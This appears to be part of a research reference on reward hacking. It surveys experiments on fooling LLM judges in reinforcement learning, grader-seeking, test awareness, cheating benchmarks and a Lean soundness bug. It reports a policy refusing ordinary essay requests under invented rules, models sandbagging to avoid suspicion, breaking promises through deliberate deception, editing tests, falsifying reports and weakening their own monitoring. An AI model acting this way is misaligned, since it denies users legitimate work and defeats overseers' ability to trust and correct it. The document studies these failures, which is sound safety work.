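The researchers also compared how well each measure separates the exploits that took hold from those that didn't. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that took hold scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure reached 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937 and propensity alone 0.847. Predicting that less accurate judges would be exploited more reached only 0.379, worse than guessing. The false-positive rate probably does well because the judges almost never accept many of the exploits, and both it and exposure can rule those out. Exposure is more useful for distinguishing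 among the exploits that a judge does accept.

The 12-out-of-12 result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the runs started from only three policies. The planted exploits also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect to find in real data. Lyu and colleagues therefore made six more policies, each with only two exploits that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one exploit was more common and the judge accepted the other more readily. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

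| Pair | Exploit | Propensity | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Took hold at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| A | Claim of a proof, with no proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| B | Punctuation mark | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| B | Reasoning opener | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| C | Claim of a proof, with no proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
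| C | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the exploit with the higher exposure took hold first. The judge accepted that exploit less often than the other in pairs A and B, and the policy produced it less often in pair C.

Exposure also predicts the timing. In the main runs, an exploit collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold, so one that earns rewards twice as fast takes about half as long. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to these runs is

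ln *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*

where *x* is the exposure and *t* the step at which the exploit takes hold. It gives about 43 steps for the exploit in the example above with an exposure of 6, and about 410 for the one with an exposure of 0.7. All the runs ended after 300 steps, and in the main runs nothing with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The formula is only approximate. In the six runs with pairs of exploits, the first exploit took hold in 62% to 73% of the predicted time.

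### Why exploits spread on hard problems

No exploit took hold on easy problems, even with an exposure as high as 9.4. The judges accepted 14.7% of the planted exploits on both sets of problems, so they were no stricter on the easy ones. The difference comes from how GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The resulting number, the advantage, determines how strongly the update reinforces the answer. If the judge accepts a share *q* of eight answers, each accepted answer has the advantage

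√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

Suppose an exploit is the only one of eight answers to pass. Then *q* is 1/8 and the advantage is 2.47. If five honest answers also pass, *q* is 6/8 and the advantage is only 0.54. The exploit therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement on the harder problem, where no honest answer passes. In the experiments, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much reinforcement on a hard problem as on an easy one. Some versions of the algorithm skip the division by the standard deviation, but the ratio would still be more than two to one.

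Rejected exploits also affect what the policy learns. When six of eight answers pass, a rejected one has an advantage of −1.62, enough to cancel three acceptances. On average, training reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. This is the comparison between cheating and honest work from the start of this reference, without the costs and penalties. An exploit that passes 60% of the time is reinforced where other answers pass 21% of the time and slightly discouraged where they pass 64%. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the false-positive rate in their score with a term based on this difference in acceptance rates, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

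Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources. The judges' acceptance rates differed in the same way on problems from a single source, but the researchers did not train on single-source problems alone.

Developers often prefer to train on problems near the limit of a model's ability, since it learns little from problems it always solves. Training on harder problems also increases the advantage of an exploit that the judge accepts. That advantage shrinks if the model gets better at the problems, so whether it learns the exploit may depend on whether it produces the exploit often enough before it learns to solve the task.

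### Blocking one exploit

A developer who discovers an exploit can add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one exploit blocked this way. In two of them, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit took hold as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had originally taken hold, and a different one replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

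Predictions based on exposure were right in three of these four runs, while predictions based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four. In the run where the exposure-based prediction was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time and the starting policy's answers overall 26% of the time, so the exploit had almost no advantage.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit takes hold. In six runs, another exploit took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most responses in a group use the first exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only something accepted more often can still gain. In the run with pair B, the punctuation mark took hold at step 40. The reasoning opener, which the judge accepted more often, took hold at step 50 and had replaced the punctuation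 mark by the end of training.

An exploit can take over from another only if the policy still produces it. In the run with pair A, the judge accepted the claim of a proof 90% of the time, but the policy had already stopped making that claim. Training therefore tends to move towards the exploit that fools the judge most often, among those the policy still samples. A developer who audits only the starting policy could dismiss an exploit that later dominates. The reasoning opener, for example, started with an exposure of 1.46 and came to dominate.

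### Exploits that nobody planted

The planting limits what these experiments can show about ordinary training. Without it, no exploit took hold, and the combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted all 14 families. The timing formula would then predict a takeover after more than 11,000 steps, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy is also small by current standards, and larger ones may find exploits outside the 14 families.

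In other experiments, policies have learned exploits that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues had planted nothing in the run that collapsed. Huang and colleagues saw a similar collapse after about 450 steps, by which time the policy was answering with single symbols or long strings of gibberish. Both groups started from 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Such models may produce stray fragments more often than Lyu and colleagues' instruction-trained policy, but neither group reports how often theirs did.

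Contaminated training data could have the same effect as planting exploits. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment on a number puzzle in which making 1% of the fine-tuning data cheating solutions was enough for the cheating to resurface during reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes a model on another model's answers could introduce exploits this way without noticing.

An exploit may also become more common as a side effect of learning the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known weaknesses by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, and praise for the response itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and giving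 health advice.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended on whether the feature had appeared mainly in good or bad responses early in training. Exploitation began at steps 68 and 116 where the feature was slightly more common in good responses, and at steps 460 and 478 where its odds of appearing were only about half as high in good responses as in bad ones. This is probably because rewarding good responses also makes the features they happen to contain more common. Six cases are too few to establish this firmly, but they suggest that an exploitable feature can become more common before the exploit itself has brought in much reward.

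On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, ordinary training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring are better to train against. They used a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality and had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Smaller judges learned to reproduce these scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the strong model's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the strong model grade the results.

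The judges that scored directly led to the usual collapse. Most policies eventually earned the top score from the judge that trained them, while their grades from the strong model fell. A larger judge only delayed this. Penalising the policy for moving away from its original behaviour did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by the strong model.

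With the reasoning judges, the strong model's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read one of these policies' responses, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When a user requested an essay about personal habits, for example, it refused and said that the platform's rules forbid essays. It then marked the end of its response and added what looked like a reviewer's note confirming that the refusal was correct, along with an invented rule banning exactly that request. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 responses they inspected. The strong model's prompt included a warning about responses designed to win a high score, but the model still graded such refusals highly, and several rewrites of the prompt did not help.

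The policy also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's. It won about 90% of the comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39% on a set of harder prompts. Another policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, about the same as OpenAI's o3. It padded its responses with false end-of-text markers, self-praise and requirements the user had never set, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as genuine. Both policies started from Llama 3.1 8B. Policies that started from the other two models scored lower.

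These results required the judges to learn from the strong model's written reasoning. Reasoning judges that had learned only from its scores led to the usual collapse. Perhaps a judge that imitates the strong model's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so the same outputs fool both. GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, may share some of these weaknesses.

This failure would be harder for a developer to detect than the collapse of a judge that scores directly, which shows up in a stronger model's grades. Here the stronger model gave the responses good grades, and the researchers had to read them to find the problem. An exposure audit would probably have missed it too. The strategy combines several tricks and emerged only after hundreds of training steps, so a few thousand samples from the starting policy would be unlikely to contain it.

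### Is a more accurate judge safer to train against?

Several of these experiments suggest that a more accurate judge is not necessarily harder to fool. Huang and colleagues gave the judge mentioned at the start of this reference extra training, which raised the share of correct answers it recognised on difficult comparisons from 49% to 62%. The answers it accepted were also more often correct. Yet the run that used this judge collapsed after 450 steps, while the run that used the less accurate original did not collapse.

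Lyu and colleagues included both judges among their four core judges, which show no clear relationship between accuracy and safety:

| Core judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Hard-problem runs in which an exploit took hold |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| The further-trained judge | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| The original judge | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

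In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's agreement with a stronger model was no better a guide. One of their judges that scored directly agreed with the strong model slightly more than a smaller reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). The strong model's grades still collapsed for policies trained against the direct judge, but not for those trained against the reasoning judge.

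The best evidence that the judge's accuracy matters comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to check each answer against a rubric. The weak judge agreed with a reference panel of three frontier models on 76% to 83% of the rubric's criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92%.

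At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase. Medical policies two and four times as large exploited the weak judge to a similar extent.

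The two groups of experiments involve different kinds of mistake. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, for a point the answer only implied, or for a statement on a related topic. Ordinary answers contain many cases like these, so a test on ordinary answers measures how well a judge handles them. But few ordinary answers consist of a lone punctuation mark, so the same test reveals little about how the judge handles those.

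Suppose a judge is right about 98% of ordinary answers but accepts a certain empty answer 60% of the time. If that empty answer makes up one in a thousand test answers, the judge's overall accuracy is 97.9%. If training then makes it 95% of the model's output, the same judge is right only 43% of the time. High test accuracy therefore protects against exploits that resemble common mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how a judge will treat answers that are rare before training.

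Fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' judge easier to fool with such answers, but it made Zhao and colleagues' judge much harder to fool. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) recommends strong general-purpose models over fine-tuned judges for reinforcement learning, partly because one general-purpose model agreed with the reference verdicts 95% of the time. But that figure does not show how the model would treat an empty answer.

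Whether the judge writes out its reasoning may also matter. xVerify, the only judge in the table that no policy exploited, gives its verdict without any written reasoning, and it accepted each of the 14 exploits on at most 0.4% of problems. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, the rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of those GPT-4o would have given. They suggest that written reasoning gives an exploit more opportunity to influence the verdict. Liu and colleagues found the opposite on open-ended tasks, where the judges that scored without writing reasoning failed first. The tasks may explain the difference, since xVerify only has to compare a short answer with a reference, while Liu and colleagues' judges had to assess quality without one.

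On open-ended tasks, even an accurate judge can reward the wrong thing if its rubric is incomplete. Models that graded with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rated the policy trained with the strong judge higher than the original, but models that graded without the rubrics rated the original higher. The trained policy's answers covered more of the rubrics' points but were less correct and less concise.

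Two recent proposals change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Neither method would stop a judge from accepting a fake reviewer's note as evidence that a criterion has been met.

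Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. They showed the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to give the same answers without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, even though the weak judge's scores were still rising. But the researchers validated this signal against the panel's verdicts, so there is no evidence yet that it would reveal an exploit that also fools the panel.

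## Do capable models act on what they believe the grader rewards?

When a policy learns by trial and error that one judge accepts a lone punctuation mark, it learns nothing about other judges. If the developer blocks that trick, the policy has to find another by chance during training. A model that can work out what its grader checks can look for a new exploit whenever an old one stops working. It can also behave well only when it expects someone to check.

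Both abilities change the cost comparison at the start of this reference. The cost of corruption, *k*, falls because the model no longer depends on producing a trick by chance. The model can also estimate the chance of detection, *d*, separately for each situation. In the earlier example, a trick earned 45 more than honest work on hard tasks. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is 90. A model that thinks detection is 90% likely expects a penalty of 81 and works honestly, but one that thinks it is 10% likely expects a penalty of 9 and cheats. If the same model thinks detection is 90% likely during safety tests and 10% likely in ordinary use, the tests will show no cheating even though the model cheats in ordinary use.

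### Reward-seeking without reward hacking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the process that supplies the training reward, the scorer of a safety test or a monitor that watches the model in use.

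A model can hack its reward without seeking reward in this sense. For example, it might habitually mark difficult software tests as "skip" without any notion of a grader. Conversely, if the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeker will do good work and has no need to hack. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can distinguish a reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model by its behavior.

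We can tell whether a model is following the request or what it believes the grader rewards when the two conflict. The researchers asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model answered 4, which matched the grader's rule instead of the request.

Models sometimes write down reasoning about their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos Preview model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In terms of the inequality, the model gave up part of *R* to lower *d*. But written reasoning is an incomplete record. A monitor that reads internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of another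 model, Claude Opus 4.8, including some where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been unreliable, because capable models suspect a test. When a prompt gave the grader and the users conflicting style preferences, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style.

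The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. They generated about 4,600 documents for each claim. One set describes an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with a compact expression, called a comprehension, than to code that uses a loop. The documents describe what the grader rewards but not how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate.

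A single claim would give ambiguous results, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions, and inferred that leadership must want them too.

The researchers avoided this problem by giving someone else the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the resulting difference the grader gap:

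grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the model tends towards the style users prefer. The text given to each copy covers both styles equally, so a model that merely writes more comprehensions after exposure to text about them has a gap of zero.

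### How the gap grew during training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Using 14 sets of coding tasks, they tested the checkpoints on conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, and the requirements of an invented European law. The conflicts concerned three neutral matters of coding style.

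On average, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to anything they had read. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

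Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a task, but to get the necessary rights it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
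|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership regards a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs software tests, which would fail if the model kept a promise not to use the tool. It made the promise, called its own plan "explicit deception" and used the tool.

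Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as the copy that learned the grader rewards completion. Learning this therefore changed little, and most of the gap between the two copies comes from the one that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promise 91% of the time, even though its documents described leadership as wanting the task finished. It would have scored well on an ordinary honesty test. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets made honesty more prominent.

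The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one.

These experiments don't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. It may value approval for its own sake, in which case its behaviour is hard to predict when it believes there is no grader. Or it may seek approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining, and could then pursue that goal once nobody is checking. The grader gap is the same in both cases. Further training against bad behaviour may not help much in either case, because it can teach the model what the grader rewards in that setting without changing the model's goals.

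### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

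A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Both had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the hacker. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the hacking more deeply. The synthetic documents never mentioned test files, so the hackers had apparently learned something more general than editing them.

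The method has important weaknesses. The trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the beliefs affected behaviour, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that it did not absorb the documents. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. But every checkpoint was fine-tuned on the same documents, so a difference in how persuasive they are about each party can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

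### Telling a model that it is in a test

The o3 results come from an old model that had received no safety training. A small experiment on a current model suggests that beliefs about testing can affect cheating too. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running two Anthropic models in a "honeypot", an environment designed to tempt a model into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line at the start of the prompt, which stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, lowered the rate to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

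The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative". It covers one environment and one wording. The author chose that wording because it had seemed the most telling in an earlier experiment, but few real prompts contain such a line. The post's title originally described the model as very paranoid, but the author changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts.

The line also gives the model information beyond the fact that it is being tested. A benchmark of behaviour presumably penalises shortcuts, so an honest but confused model might read the line as a clarification of the task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) gives an example of such confusion. When told that a chess game would test "your ability", OpenAI's Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned it. When Hoang added a file defining the phrase as the model's own reasoning,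 Astra used the program in none of five games. Five games are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but some apparent cheating clearly depends on how a developer words the rules.

Explicit warnings have also reduced cheating in other models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more under warnings, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. The effect of the notice given to Fable 5.2 is more surprising because that notice contained no rule or threat.

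### Visible cheating in the newest models

Several recent tests find little cheating in the newest models. A TechRadar article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), has a headline about a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. The report comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety benchmarks run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward hacking test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

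OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures compare developers at one moment, so they don't show how much any developer's models have improved. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than corrupting checks as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

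Rankings depend heavily on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2 looked so honest there that peralice at first suspected the graders had flagged it by mistake. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. On this limited evidence, peralice estimates that Fable 5.2 lies, overstates its results and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

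Direct evidence of improvement over time is scarcer. OpenAI reports that in a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In peralice's honeypot, the rate without the notice fell from 57% for Fable 5.1 to 34% for Fable 5.2. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of that test, gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. The tasks differ too much from Gray Swan's for a comparison.

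### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

Newer models may really cheat less. The same Chinese account reports the Institute's view that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, as well as on its capabilities, so better training could reduce it. OpenAI credits changes to Astra's training, from the initial data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's simulation is fairly good evidence because it used real coding tasks, which probably look less like tests than a honeypot does.

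Alternatively, newer models may be better at recognising tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect when someone is testing them. Transformer, an AI newsletter, raised the same concern about Astra when it came out. OpenAI also mentions limitations from test awareness in Astra's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release.

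In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic investigators examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, they linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic's report gives little or no information about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

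The honeypot results fit either explanation, or a mixture. Suppose that without the notice, Fable 5.2 recognised the honeypot as a test in a share *x* of runs and then cheated 7% of the time, as it did when told. Its cheating rate in the remaining runs, *u*, must satisfy

34% = 7% × *x* + *u* × (1 − *x*)

| Share of runs in which Fable 5.2 recognised the test (*x*) | Cheating rate in the other runs (*u*) |
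|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 23% | 42% |
| 46% | 57% |

The whole fall from Fable 5.1's 57% is real improvement if the newer model never recognised the test. If it recognised the test in 46% of runs, there was no improvement, because it cheated as often as Fable 5.1 whenever it suspected nothing. Anthropic's 43% is close to 46%, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. But the audits used different situations, so 43% is not an estimate of how often the model recognised the test here.

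Cheating may also have become harder to see. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. peralice almost dismissed Fable 5.2's misreported numbers as a grader's mistake, which shows how easily such cases can be missed. Agents have also interfered with monitoring outside tests. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own safety monitoring. It said this could be benign over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

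Contrastive documents could help separate these explanations, since Højmark and colleagues expect the method to work for other behaviours that test awareness distorts. A developer could teach one copy of a model that someone reviews every run in a certain environment, and teach another copy that nobody reviews any of them. If both copies rarely cheated, the improvement would probably be real. But Højmark and colleagues are unsure how long the method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice the implanted belief and hide how it would otherwise behave.

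## Are formal proof checkers harder to corrupt?

A model can learn what a person or an LLM judge tends to reward and supply it. A formal proof checker instead applies fixed logical rules to every step of a proof, so its verdict doesn't depend on how the proof is worded or whether the model thinks someone is watching.

The checker that AI developers use most is Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Human and AI authors usually rely on tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps of a proof. Lean translates the source code into a fully explicit proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step. Nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI, because a mistake in either should only produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

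A small kernel is meant to make *k*, the cost of corruption in the inequality at the start of this reference, very high. To get a false theorem accepted, a cheat has to find a flaw in a short program that many experts have read. For most true theorems, writing a proof should be easier than finding such a flaw. A false theorem can't be proved honestly, so the protection depends entirely on how hard the flaw is to find.

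### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no marked gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described what followed in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. A contradiction implies every statement, so anyone with this proof could "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour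 after the report, and Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 announced a corrected version.

The kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain data type definitions. De Moura calls this an implementation bug, meaning that Lean's logic is sound but the kernel did not fully follow it. Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the same part and rejects the error. The disproof bypassed that stage with a metaprogram (code inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file) that sent the faulty definition straight to the kernel.

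According to the LessWrong post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar found the bug and knowingly used it to publicise the launch of a company, so no AI deceived its user here. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. The post adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

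### Hostile code in the same process

Lean had fixed another kernel bug only days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it too let a metaprogram get any theorem accepted. But Lean's release note of 22 July 2026 treats it as much less serious, because the hostile code has to run in the same process as the kernel and share its memory. Such code already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

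This is tampering, and Lean's developers had known about the weakness for years. In a discussion with Adjedj, Sebastian Ullrich called running metaprograms in the same process as the system "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" (Adjedj and Ullrich, 2023). A tool called comparator addresses this by running the submitted file in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can do. It then exports the finished proof as plain data, and a kernel outside the sandbox checks that data, so hostile code in the file never runs in the same process as the kernel.

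Isolation protects against the bug that Hulin found, but not against the Collatz bug. In the Collatz case, the metaprogram only had to build the faulty definition. The definition then passed through the export as ordinary data, and the kernel that received it skipped the same check. The Collatz disproof exploited a flaw in how the checker reads its input, and isolation cannot remove that kind of flaw.

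After the incident, the developers searched the kernel for similar problems. Lean's August 2026 release notes list twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July. Three of those five bugs either require hostile code in the same process or don't affect comparator for some other reason. The other two, the Collatz bug and one more, can still let a false proof pass when Lean's own kernel checks it in isolation.

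### What a second checker adds

An independent checker is a separate program, written by other people, that applies the same logical rules. One such checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, did not have the Collatz bug, but it still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated mistake. Jeremy Chen had reported that mistake, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

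One proof could exploit both mistakes because both programs read the same file, and its author can tailor different details to each program. Lean's kernel never checked a certain expression. The old version of nanoda checked it but failed to verify one name inside it, and the disproof contained an expression that passed this incomplete check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix in Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

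A second checker therefore protects much better against accidents than against attacks. An honest author is extremely unlikely to hit gaps in both checkers by accident with the same expression. But an attacker can exploit any gap in each checker, even if the two gaps are unrelated.

Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a given attacker can find. If the flaws are independent, the attacker has a 1% chance of defeating both of two checkers and a one in 100,000 chance of defeating all five of five. If the attacker is a better model and the chance for each checker is 50%, those figures rise to 25% and about 3%. Extra checkers still help, but each one offers less protection against a stronger attacker.

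Checkers are also not independent when they share a design. Lean4lean, a third checker, copied its treatment of these data types from the official kernel and had the same bug. However, a developer can require proof checkers to be unanimous with little downside, whereas a panel of human judges usually has to settle for a majority. Correct checkers agree on every valid proof, so a single rejection is enough reason to investigate.

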